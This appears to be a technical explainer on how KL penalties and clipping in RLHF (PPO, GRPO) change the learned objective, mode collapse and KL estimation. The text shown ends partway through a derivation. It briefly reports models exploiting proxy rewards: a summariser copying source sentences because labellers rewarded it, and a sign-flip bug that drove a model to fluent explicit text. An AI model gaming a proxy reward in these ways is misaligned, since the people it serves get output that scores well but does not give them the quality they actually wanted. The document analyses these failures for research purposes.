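# KL penalties and clipping in RLHF: how stabilising terms change the learned objective, and how to detect the distortion

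## What does RLHF optimise, and which stabilising terms are added?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers to the same prompt, and a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers get high scores from the second model. OpenAI used the method in 2022 to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, and it has since become a standard stage in training chat models.

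Engineers rarely maximise the score alone. They add a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and they limit how far an update can push the probability of any one token (a word or a piece of one). Both additions are meant to keep training stable, but they also become part of the objective, so the model may behave differently from one trained on the score alone.

### From comparisons to a score

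Ouyang, Wu and colleagues built InstructGPT in three steps (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). First, they trained GPT-3 to imitate example answers written by about 40 contractors, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, they trained the SFT model with reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts without human labels, using the reward model to score its answers.

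A reward model takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a number $r(x,y)$. Learning that number from comparisons requires some link between scores and preferences. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write as

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

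When two responses have equal scores, people prefer each one 50% of the time. They prefer a response that scores one point higher 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher 88% of the time. Only the difference between scores affects these percentages, so the zero point is arbitrary.

The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on data from four-fifths of the labellers came close to that, predicting the choices of the rest about 70% of the time, but the resulting score is still imprecise. Ouyang and colleagues also acknowledge that the preferences are those of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)".

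So $r$ is a proxy reward. It approximates an intended reward, the quality people actually want, which nobody can compute directly. Write $\pi$ for the policy, meaning the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The plain objective of RLHF is the expected proxy reward:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

RLHF optimises the average score that a reward model gives to the policy's answers on prompts drawn from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. Where a program can check the answer, as with a maths result or a software test, that check can replace the reward model, and the reward is called "verifiable". Lambert points out in *Lecture 3* of an online course on RLHF that the algorithms stay the same.

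### Policy gradients, PPO and GRPO

No derivative passes through the act of sampling a word, so engineers cannot simply differentiate the score. The policy gradient gets round this by sampling responses first and then making their tokens more or less likely, depending on how well the responses did. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the usual estimate:

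$$\hat g = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[\hat A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\big].$$

Here $a_t$ is the token at position $t$, $s_t$ is the prompt plus everything before that token, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters. The advantage $\hat A_t$ is how much better the response scored than some baseline. In an example from Lambert, four responses to one prompt have rewards of 0.8, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5. Weighting by the raw rewards would raise the probability of all four, including the worst. Subtracting their average, 0.55, gives advantages of 0.25, −0.25, 0.05 and −0.05, so the update favours the better two and suppresses the others. A baseline that does not depend on the sampled token reduces noise in the gradient. It leaves the average gradient unchanged because the probabilities of all possible tokens always sum to one.

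Sampling fresh responses for every small step is wasteful, and it is tempting to take several steps on the same batch. Schulman and colleagues found that doing this with the plain policy gradient often caused destructively large updates. After one step the batch already comes from a slightly outdated model, the sampling policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$. Their algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), tracks the probability ratio $\rho_t = \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)$ and maximises

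$$L(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big].$$

The clip function limits $\rho_t$ to a range set by $\varepsilon$. A token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its $\rho_t$ rises above this range, and a token with a negative advantage stops contributing once its $\rho_t$ falls below it.

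The original evidence for clipping came from seven simulated robotics tasks. Scores were scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result on each task gets 1. Policies trained by reusing samples with no safeguard averaged −0.39, because they did far worse than random on one task. Policies trained with clipping at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ averaged 0.82. The effect is large, but these policies were networks with two layers of 64 units, far smaller than a language model.

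PPO normally trains a second network to predict the reward from each partial response, and uses its predictions as the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops that network. It samples a group of $G$ responses to each prompt and compares them with one another:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, and $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in response $i$ gets the same advantage. For the four rewards above, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.18 gives advantages of 1.39, −1.39, 0.28 and −0.28. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping.

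### Measuring drift with KL divergence

The penalty for drift needs a measure of how far apart two policies are. KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from one distribution, of the log of its probability divided by the other's:

$$\text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

Suppose a model can answer only "yes" or "no". The reference policy, the frozen model against which the penalty measures distance, says each half the time. The trained policy says "yes" 90% of the time. Averaging over the trained policy's answers,

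$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37.$$

The unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural. Averaging over the reference's answers instead gives 0.51, so the order of the two policies matters. RLHF averages over the trained policy's answers. This direction is usually called reverse KL, though *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) calls it forward KL. Lambert explains in *Regularization* that it gives a large penalty when the trained policy puts probability on answers that are unlikely under the reference. If the reference answers "no" 1% of the time and the trained policy does so half the time, the divergence is 1.61 nats.

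With penalty weight $\beta$, the objective becomes

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where the KL term is averaged over prompts, and a larger $\beta$ holds the policy closer to the reference.

### Where the KL penalty came from

The KL penalty predates large language models. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network on data, froze a copy, and used reinforcement learning to improve melodies and molecule designs while penalising divergence from the copy. They added the penalty because hand-written rewards are incomplete and shouldn't be fully trusted, and because a policy optimised for those rewards alone loses the variety it learned from data. The mathematics came from an older field, KL control. One of the methods they adapted penalised divergence from the previous iteration's policy, which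 they replaced with a fixed pretrained model.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the KL penalty to GPT-2 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They subtracted $\beta \log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$, which on average equals the KL penalty, from the reward of each response. Without the penalty, the model produced incoherent text. When rewarded for positive sentiment, it continued unrelated passages of fiction with "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The penalty also kept the policy within the range where the reward model's scores were meaningful, since a reward model is unreliable on text unlike anything in its training data. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gives the same reason for the penalty.

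The KL penalty also had another purpose, which complicates the claim that it "distorts" the goal. In the style tasks, labellers judged only style, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, so its effect was part of what they wanted. The penalty did not control whether the content was good, as a bug showed. The bug flipped the signs of the reward and the penalty together, in a way that made the model seek low ratings while staying close to natural language. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model wrote fluent explicit text whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished.

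Ziegler and colleagues also noticed that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds could end at quite different KL values. For some experiments they therefore chose a target KL and let a controller adjust $\beta$:

$$e_t = \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{\text{KL}_t - \text{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\, e_t).$$

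If the target is 10 nats and the policy sits at 15, the controller clips the relative error from 0.5 to 0.2 and raises $\beta$ by 2%. Thirty-five such steps in a row would double $\beta$. The sentiment task did use a target of 10 nats, over continuations of 24 tokens, or about 0.4 nats per token. That is roughly the yes/no example repeated at every token, so the policy could move fairly far from the reference model. The controller made runs comparable, but it also made $\beta$ a product of training, so the written objective changed from step to step.

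InstructGPT kept the penalty and applied it at each token, relative to the SFT model, to curb over-optimisation of the reward model. Most recent implementations had abandoned the controller by 2024, when *Unpacking DPO and PPO* fixed $\beta$ at 0.05 for most runs. GRPO moved the penalty from the reward to the loss, so it no longer passes through the advantage. *DeepSeekMath* set $\beta$ to 0.04, and the first reinforcement learning stage of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used 0.001.

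As of 2026, practice is split on whether to penalise KL to a reference policy. Lambert still describes it as the most popular form of regularisation in RLHF, but reports in *Lecture 10* that recipes for tool-using agents, including GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have dropped it, and that their designers worry more about drift from the sampling policy.

### Two anchors

The KL penalty and clipping compare the current policy with different older policies, which causes a lot of confusion.

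The KL penalty measures the policy's distance from the reference policy, which is normally frozen throughout training. Because the penalty applies to every response for as long as the policy differs from the reference, it changes the optimum. The best policy under $J_\beta$ is a reweighted version of the reference (the tilted distribution), which in general does not have the highest expected reward.

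Clipping measures how far the policy has moved from the sampling policy, which is replaced with every new batch. At the first step on a batch, every probability ratio is 1, and Schulman and colleagues note that the clipped and unclipped objectives agree there to first order. Clipping can therefore take effect only on later steps, after the policy has changed. The main *DeepSeekMath* run made a single update per batch, so clipping should have had no effect, even though it appears in the objective.

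Clipping limits how much the policy changes per batch, but only the KL penalty penalises its total distance from the reference policy. For example, a token might have a probability of 0.2 under the reference policy and, after many batches, 0.60 under the sampling policy. If the current update raises that to 0.63, the probability ratio is 1.05, well inside a clipping range of 0.2, so clipping has no effect. The log-ratio to the reference is 1.15, and the KL penalty subtracts $\beta$ times that amount from the reward whenever the token is sampled. At 5% growth per batch, the probability would rise from 0.2 to 0.63 in about 24 batches without ever triggering the clip.

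The KL penalty towards a reference policy is easy to confuse with terms that control the size of each policy update. The 2017 PPO paper includes a KL penalty whose weight doubles or halves to hit a target, but this penalty measures distance to the previous policy and averages over that policy's actions. *KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) shows that a KL term between successive policies, with a weight that varies from sample to sample, reproduces the gradient of clipping exactly. This result concerns step control and does not show that clipping can replace the penalty towards a reference. The notation can also cause confusion, because *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) writes $\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}$ for the pretrained model, while PPO uses that symbol for the sampling policy.

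Some methods update the reference policy during training instead of keeping it fixed. *DeepSeek-R1* replaced its reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps, and the iterative version of GRPO resets it at the start of each round. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) measures KL to the previous iteration's policy and acknowledges that this effectively weakens the penalty. If the reference were reset at every batch, it would be the same as the sampling policy, and no term in the objective would keep the trained policy close to the starting model.

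### Three gaps

A trained policy can differ from the one people wanted for three separate reasons.

The specification gap is the difference between the intended objective and the written one. Ziegler and colleagues trained a summariser with 60,000 human labels, and labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news articles. The model mostly copied, taking whole sentences straight from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, which is also quick to check for. Better optimisation would not have helped, because the proxy reward favoured copying. A KL penalty can widen or narrow this gap, depending on whether people wanted the text to resemble the reference.

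The gradient gap is the difference between the gradient of the written objective and the gradient that the code follows. Clipping creates this gap deliberately by zeroing some tokens' contributions. The KL penalty can create it by mistake, because code usually estimates the divergence from sampled tokens, and *Probe with Participation Trophies* warns that differentiating a log-ratio on fixed samples does not generally give the gradient of the KL. A change in the policy alters both each token's log-ratio and how often each token is sampled, and holding the samples fixed leaves out the second effect.

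Even with the right gradient, training may not reach the best policy. The optimisation gap between the written objective's optimum and the policy reached is hard to measure in most runs because the optimum is unknown. Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the optimum for a 124-million-parameter model with a known sentiment reward by drawing many continuations from the reference policy and reweighting them. After 2 million training continuations, the number used in their main experiments, the policy earned clearly less reward than the optimum at the same KL. Longer training closed most of the gap. They had no estimate of the optimum at larger KL values, where it would have required an impractical number of samples.

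## Which policy does a KL penalty make optimal?

The tilted distribution, which maximises the KL-penalised objective $J_\beta$, has an exact formula, so the reward, the reference policy and β determine the policy that training should reach. The formula is also relevant to the common belief that the KL penalty keeps a model's answers varied.

Suppose a model can give three answers to a prompt, A, B and C, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The reference policy gives A 90% of the time, B 9% and C 1%, so it hardly ever gives the best answer, and its expected reward is 0.11.

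### Deriving the tilted distribution

Take one prompt and leave it out of the notation. Writing out the KL divergence puts the whole objective under a single sum:

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

Now take $-\beta$ outside the sum and write $r(y)/\beta$ as the logarithm of $e^{r(y)/\beta}$:

$$J_\beta(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

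This is nearly a KL divergence, but the terms in the denominator do not sum to one. Call their sum $Z$ and divide by it to get a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Substituting this back in gives

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The policy does not affect the first term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives this short proof. Tan and Hong (2025) point out in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* that the result follows from the objective, whichever algorithm optimises it. The result assumes that the model can represent any distribution over answers.

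The best policy therefore multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that the probabilities sum to 1. With β = 1, the multipliers for A, B and C are 1, 2.7 and 7.4. With β = 0.25, they are 1, 55 and 2,981.

| Policy | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 2) | Expected reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.11 | 0 |
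| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.739 | 0.201 | 0.061 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Optimum, β = 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.138 | 0.837 | 1.81 | 3.67 |

With β = 1, a perfectly trained policy still gives the worst answer about three-quarters of the time. With β = 0.25, it mostly gives the best answer, C. Always giving C would raise the expected reward to 2, but with a KL divergence of 4.61 nats, the objective would be 0.85, below the optimum of 0.89.

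*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula with calculus, using a Lagrange multiplier to keep the probabilities summing to one. The derivation shows that, at the optimum, $r(y) - \beta\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ has the same value for every answer. With β = 0.25, that value is 0.89 for all three answers. If it were higher for one answer, moving some probability to that answer would raise the objective.

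### The reference model's habits become part of the reward

Splitting the logarithm in the KL divergence gives another way to write the objective:

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big] + \beta H(\pi), \qquad H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi(y).$$

Here $H$ is the entropy, which measures how spread out the answers are. The other new term, $\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, acts as an extra reward for answers the reference model is likely to write. With β = 1, the combined rewards of A, B and C are −0.11, −1.41 and −2.61, which reverses their original order. With β = 0.25, they are −0.03, 0.40 and 0.85, which keeps it.

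So the reference model's common behaviours have an advantage over its rare ones. The common ones include grammar and staying on topic, which Ziegler and colleagues wanted to keep, but also stock phrases and common mistakes. Only the entropy term favours variety. Without it, the best policy at β = 1 would always give answer A.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, object to controlling both terms with a single number. They give entropy its own weight α, so the optimal policy becomes proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\, e^{r(y)/\alpha}$. In the example, keeping β at 0.25 but raising α to 1 gives probabilities of 0.20, 0.31 and 0.49. The policy becomes more varied, and its expected reward falls from 1.81 to 1.28.

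### The Bayesian reading

The tilted distribution has the same form as Bayes' rule. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the reference policy as the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence and the optimum as the posterior. At β = 1 the evidence favours C over A by 7.4 to 1, but the prior favours A by 90 to 1, so A is still about 12 times as likely as C. Training then means approximating the posterior with a language model. On this view, it can fail because the chosen posterior is wrong, which corresponds roughly to the specification gap, or because the model approximates the right posterior badly, which corresponds roughly to the optimisation gap.

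Without the penalty, the objective loses its prior and becomes expected reward alone, so the best policy gives C every time. Korbak and colleagues argue that the objective causes this collapse, and that neither better exploration nor a perfect reward would prevent it. They concede that people who want a translation or a summary may only care about the single best output, but argue that a spread of outputs is still useful because it shows how uncertain the model is.

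If several answers tie for the highest reward, expected reward does not distinguish between them. Dymetman notes that always giving one correct answer scores exactly as well as giving a mixture of all of them. Training tends not to stay neutral, however. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study an idealised case in which each answer has its own adjustable score (a logit) and follow the exact gradient of expected reward. For answers $i$ and $j$ with probabilities $p$ and advantages $a$,

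$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j.$$

If two correct answers have the same positive advantage, the more likely one gets the larger update, so the gap between their probabilities grows. The gap grows more slowly as wrong answers become rare, because the advantages shrink towards zero, but without a KL penalty nothing reverses it. The KL penalty opposes this growth by making one particular mixture of correct answers better than all the others.

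In ordinary Bayesian inference, the data determine how strong the evidence is, but here an engineer sets that strength by choosing β. Korbak and colleagues admit that their Bayesian account offers little guidance on such choices. They also say it does not yet explain why reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during training. If rewards were normally distributed, the optimal policies for different values of β would follow that relation, but a training run need not pass through those policies.

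### Does the penalty preserve diversity?

Korbak and colleagues credit the penalty with preserving the original model's fluency and diversity. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, come close to saying the opposite. ("Mode collapse" means settling on one kind of answer when several are good.) Their argument starts from the ratio between two answers under the optimum, in which $Z$ cancels:

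$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

If the rewards are equal, the last term vanishes and β drops out. If B and C both had a reward of 1, B would stay nine times as likely as C, as it is under the reference policy, whether β was 10 or 0.001. Dymetman shows that when every answer is either right or wrong, as β falls, the optimum approaches the reference policy with the wrong answers filtered out.

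Whether that counts as preserving diversity depends on the definition of diversity. The optimum keeps all of the reference policy's variety among correct answers. GX-Chen and colleagues want every high-reward answer to have a high probability, which a filtered reference doesn't achieve whenever the reference policy strongly prefers one correct answer. Both sides have the mathematics right, and I think much of the disagreement is about which definition to use.

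When two responses have different rewards, the optimal policy multiplies the ratio of their probabilities under the reference policy by the exponential of the reward gap divided by β. With β = 0.001, the value DeepSeek-R1 used in its first reinforcement learning stage, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies that ratio by $e^{100}$, which is more than $10^{43}$, in favour of the better response. A reward model gives almost every response a slightly different score, so at such a small β the highest-scoring response to each prompt would get nearly all the probability, even if people could barely tell it from the others.

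Between these extremes, the optimum can be more varied than the reference policy. The reference in the example has an entropy of 0.36 nats, while the optimum has 0.72 at β = 1 and 0.52 at β = 0.25. At β ≈ 0.44, A and C are equally likely and all three answers have probabilities close to a third. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this kind of crossover on a toy policy that chose among 100 tokens. The ratio formula predicted that the policy would switch from a likely answer with reward 0.75 to a rarer one with reward 1 at β ≈ 0.132, and the trained policies switched at a β between 0.15 and 0.10. Whether the optimum is more concentrated than human answers therefore depends on the reward, the reference policy and the human answers themselves, so the caution in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) is justified.

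Language models can collapse further than the formula predicts. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to pick 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number. All but one of the ordinary KL-penalised runs ended up always giving the same answer. Most settled on 1, which the starting model already preferred. The formula also makes 1 more likely, so any run that settled on 2 missed the optimum. The drift that Sinha and colleagues describe is a plausible cause.

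Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove that if the best strategy's reward exceeds the next best by enough, relative to β, the penalised optimum puts nearly all its probability on the best one. A strategy here is a group of responses that training tends to reinforce together. The theorem treats each strategy as a single option with a fixed reward, which can greatly change the optimum. Suppose the reference model uses two methods equally often, and they succeed 90% and 60% of the time. With β = 0.01, the optimum over individual responses gives wrong answers almost no probability and uses the methods in a ratio of 60 to 40. Treating the methods as single options with rewards of 0.9 and 0.6 gives a ratio of about $10^{13}$ to 1. The second calculation applies only if training can switch between methods but cannot make either more reliable.

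### Reverse and forward KL

Many researchers blame mode collapse on the direction of the KL divergence. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026), for example, says that reverse KL causes it and that the natural fix is forward KL, which averages over the target distribution instead of the policy.

The intuition comes from fitting a simple distribution to a complicated one. If a single bell curve has to approximate a target with two peaks, minimising reverse KL places it on one peak, while minimising forward KL stretches it over both. A flexible distribution can match both peaks whichever direction is minimised, as GX-Chen and colleagues demonstrate. They also point out that the intuition concerns distance to a target, whereas the penalty in RLHF measures distance to the reference policy. Reversing the penalty to $\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ changes the target itself, which becomes

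$$\pi^*_{\text{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)},$$

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. (The formula assumes that the reference policy gives some probability to a highest-reward answer.) Applied to the three answers, the two penalties give these optima:

| Penalty | β | A | B | C | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
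| Reverse KL | 1 | 0.739 | 0.201 | 0.061 | 0.72 |
| Forward KL | 1 | 0.445 | 0.088 | 0.467 | 0.93 |
| Reverse KL | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.138 | 0.837 | 0.52 |
| Forward KL | 0.25 | 0.112 | 0.022 | 0.865 | 0.46 |

Forward KL gives a more varied policy than reverse KL at β = 1 but a less varied one at β = 0.25. The same β does not mean the same strength for both penalties, so the table can't be used to rank them, but it shows that forward KL does not guarantee any particular spread. Equally rewarded answers keep their reference ratio under either penalty. As β approaches zero, the probability of a low-reward answer shrinks in proportion to β under forward KL, but exponentially in 1/β under reverse KL.

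Training with a forward KL penalty is also not equivalent to minimising a forward KL. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, apart from trivial cases, the gradient of the forward-penalised objective does not match that of a forward KL towards any fixed target. Minimising the forward KL to the tilted distribution would require supervised training on samples from that distribution, which are hard to obtain.

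The direction of the KL penalty can still matter in practice. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared forward and reverse KL on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and got better maths results with reverse KL, probably because forward KL kept entropy higher than was useful. The comparison covers only one small model and one variant of GRPO, but it fits the usual intuition that forward KL keeps more variety.

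The intuition also holds when a model cannot represent the target. Dymetman built a toy model that writes three tokens from a vocabulary of three, where an answer is correct if the first and last tokens match. The model conditions only on the previous token, so it cannot use the first token when it writes the last. At β = 0.2, the trained policy put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on just one of them. The model could represent other policies much closer to the filtered reference, but they gave fewer correct answers, and at small β correctness dominates the objective. Real language models condition on all the preceding text and are far less limited. Even so, Dymetman cites proofs that some filtered distributions cannot be represented by any standard autoregressive model. A toy model that could represent its target also collapsed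 at small β.

### Changing the reward to get variety

If the objective asks for a narrow policy, one remedy is to change what it asks for. GX-Chen and colleagues propose Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). It sets a threshold for a good answer and picks the good answer $z$ that the reference model finds most likely. Every good answer $y$ then gets the reward

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\big(\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big).$$

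The added term cancels the effect of the reference model's probabilities among good answers, so these answers all become equally likely at the optimum. With a threshold of 1 and β = 0.25, the example's probabilities become 0.08, 0.46 and 0.46. The expected reward under the original scores falls from 1.81 to 1.37, because MARA makes B and C equally likely once both have passed the threshold, even though their scores differ. This does no harm when correct answers all score the same, but it could do a lot of harm when differences between a reward model's high scores reflect real differences in quality.

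When asked to choose 1 or 2, many MARA runs gave both numbers nearly equally often and kept the correct format. The results on open-ended chat are less clear. Out of ten responses per prompt, GRPO produced an average of 3.96 distinct kinds of answer, compared with 4.14 for MARA with reverse KL and 4.62 with forward KL. The standard errors are about 0.25, so the gain with reverse KL could easily be noise, and a measure of difference in meaning did not improve. In a drug-design task, MARA found 6,834 good molecules, compared with 6,569 for the standard method, but this advantage disappeared or reversed under some other settings.

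### Preference collapse

Diversity matters in another way when people disagree. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if a share $p$ of people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, the reward gap is $\log(p/(1-p))$. Putting that into the ratio formula gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The policy matches people's preferences if β is 1 and the reference policy gives both answers equally often. In other cases there is a mismatch, even with a perfect reward model. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call this mismatch an algorithmic bias in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, and use "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which minority preferences count for almost nothing.

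A small β makes the optimal policy exaggerate majority preferences. Slocum and colleagues give an example in which 80% of people prefer one of two answers. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives both answers equally often, the optimal policy gives the preferred answer 99.9999% of the time. They report that β usually lies between 0.01 and 0.1.

The reference policy also adds a bias, which can work against the majority preference. Suppose 70% of people would rather have coffee recommended than tea, but the reference model recommends coffee only 20% of the time. With β = 1, the optimal policy recommends coffee 37% of the time. Xiao and colleagues prove that replacing KL with another divergence from the same family (the f-divergences) does not remove this bias.

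They also sampled pairs of responses from two language models and found that the reference model usually assigned one response a vastly higher probability than the other. They suspect that differences in length are the cause, since every extra token lowers a response's probability. This makes the finding hard to interpret as a loss of minority opinions. A model can recommend tea in thousands of ways, and the probability that it recommends tea is the total probability of all of them.

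Dymetman notes that the optimum, the tilted distribution, gives every response some probability if the reference policy does and rewards have an upper limit. Preferences of exactly 0% or 100% would need a reference policy that already had them. This is a fair objection to the word "collapse", but in practice nobody will ever sample an answer with a probability of $10^{-43}$. Because every response keeps some probability, the penalised objective also cannot completely rule out a harmful one.

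It is unclear whether a model should match the spread of opinion. Raters disagree about 37% of the time in the preference data that Slocum and colleagues used, and they acknowledge that much of this may be random error. If so, favouring the majority cancels out mistakes, as a vote would. An 80% preference also gives the same Bradley-Terry score whether four in five people firmly prefer one answer or everyone slightly prefers it and sometimes chooses the other.

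The reference policy biases the optimum, but it also helps keep the model's text readable. Xiao and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus of weight 1, which makes the optimum match the reward model's preferences exactly. In practice, OPT-1.3B stopped producing readable text. Its perplexity, which is usually low for natural text, was 2,344, compared with about 7 under the KL penalty. They then kept the reference term only for responses to which the reference model assigns very low probability. Models trained this way produced normal text, and the mismatch with the reward model's preferences fell by 41% on OPT and 29% on Llama-2-7B.

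Slocum and colleagues tested their separate entropy weight with a version of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model and has the same optimum in theory. On the hardest questions in a school maths set, with 128 attempts per question, the extra entropy raised the success rate by 10% over ordinary DPO. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium questions.

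## Does the code follow the gradient of the KL penalty?

We can expect training to reach the tilted distribution only if its updates follow the gradient of $J_\beta$, and in many implementations they don't. GRPO's usual code penalises a different divergence from the one in its written objective, and one natural way of coding the penalty applies no penalty.

### Estimating the KL from samples

The KL divergence between two language models is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ responses of 100 tokens, so nobody can compute it exactly. Engineers instead average some formula over responses that the policy has written. Three formulas are common. With $w = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$, they are

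$$K1 = -\log w, \qquad K2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log w)^2, \qquad K3 = w - 1 - \log w.$$

K1 is the log-ratio from the definition of KL. K3 adds $w - 1$, which averages to zero over the policy's own samples, so K1 and K3 both average to the true KL. K2 approximates the KL well when the two policies are close.

In the earlier example, the model can answer only "yes" or "no". The reference gives each answer half the time and the policy answers "yes" 90% of the time, so the true KL is 0.37 nats.

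| Estimator | Value for "yes" | Value for "no" | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| K2 | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| K3 | 0.14 | 2.39 | 0.37 | 0.67 |

K3 is popular because it is never negative and is supposed to be less noisy than K1. It is less noisy when the policies are close. If the policy said "yes" 60% of the time, K3's standard deviation would be about 36 times smaller than K1's. At 90% K3 is no longer less noisy, and further out it can be noisier. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimated the KL from a narrow bell curve to a wide one, where the true value is 1.13. In four runs of 10,000 samples each, K1 gave between 1.126 and 1.135, while K3 gave between 0.66 and 0.98. K3's expected value is still correct in this case, but its variance is infinite.

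### In the reward or in the loss

Code can use an estimate in two places. Ziegler and colleagues put K1 in the reward, where the code treats it as a fixed number. The policy gradient then makes heavily penalised responses less likely. (If GRPO's division by the standard deviation comes after the subtraction, it rescales the penalty too.)

GRPO adds β times the K3 estimate for each token to the loss that training minimises. The software then differentiates this term along with the rest of the loss.

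The two placements look interchangeable, but they compute different things. Let $k(y)$ be any of the three estimators. The policy appears twice in the average of $k$, once in the formula and once in the choice of samples, so the product rule gives two terms:

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[k(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[k(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla k(y)\big].$$

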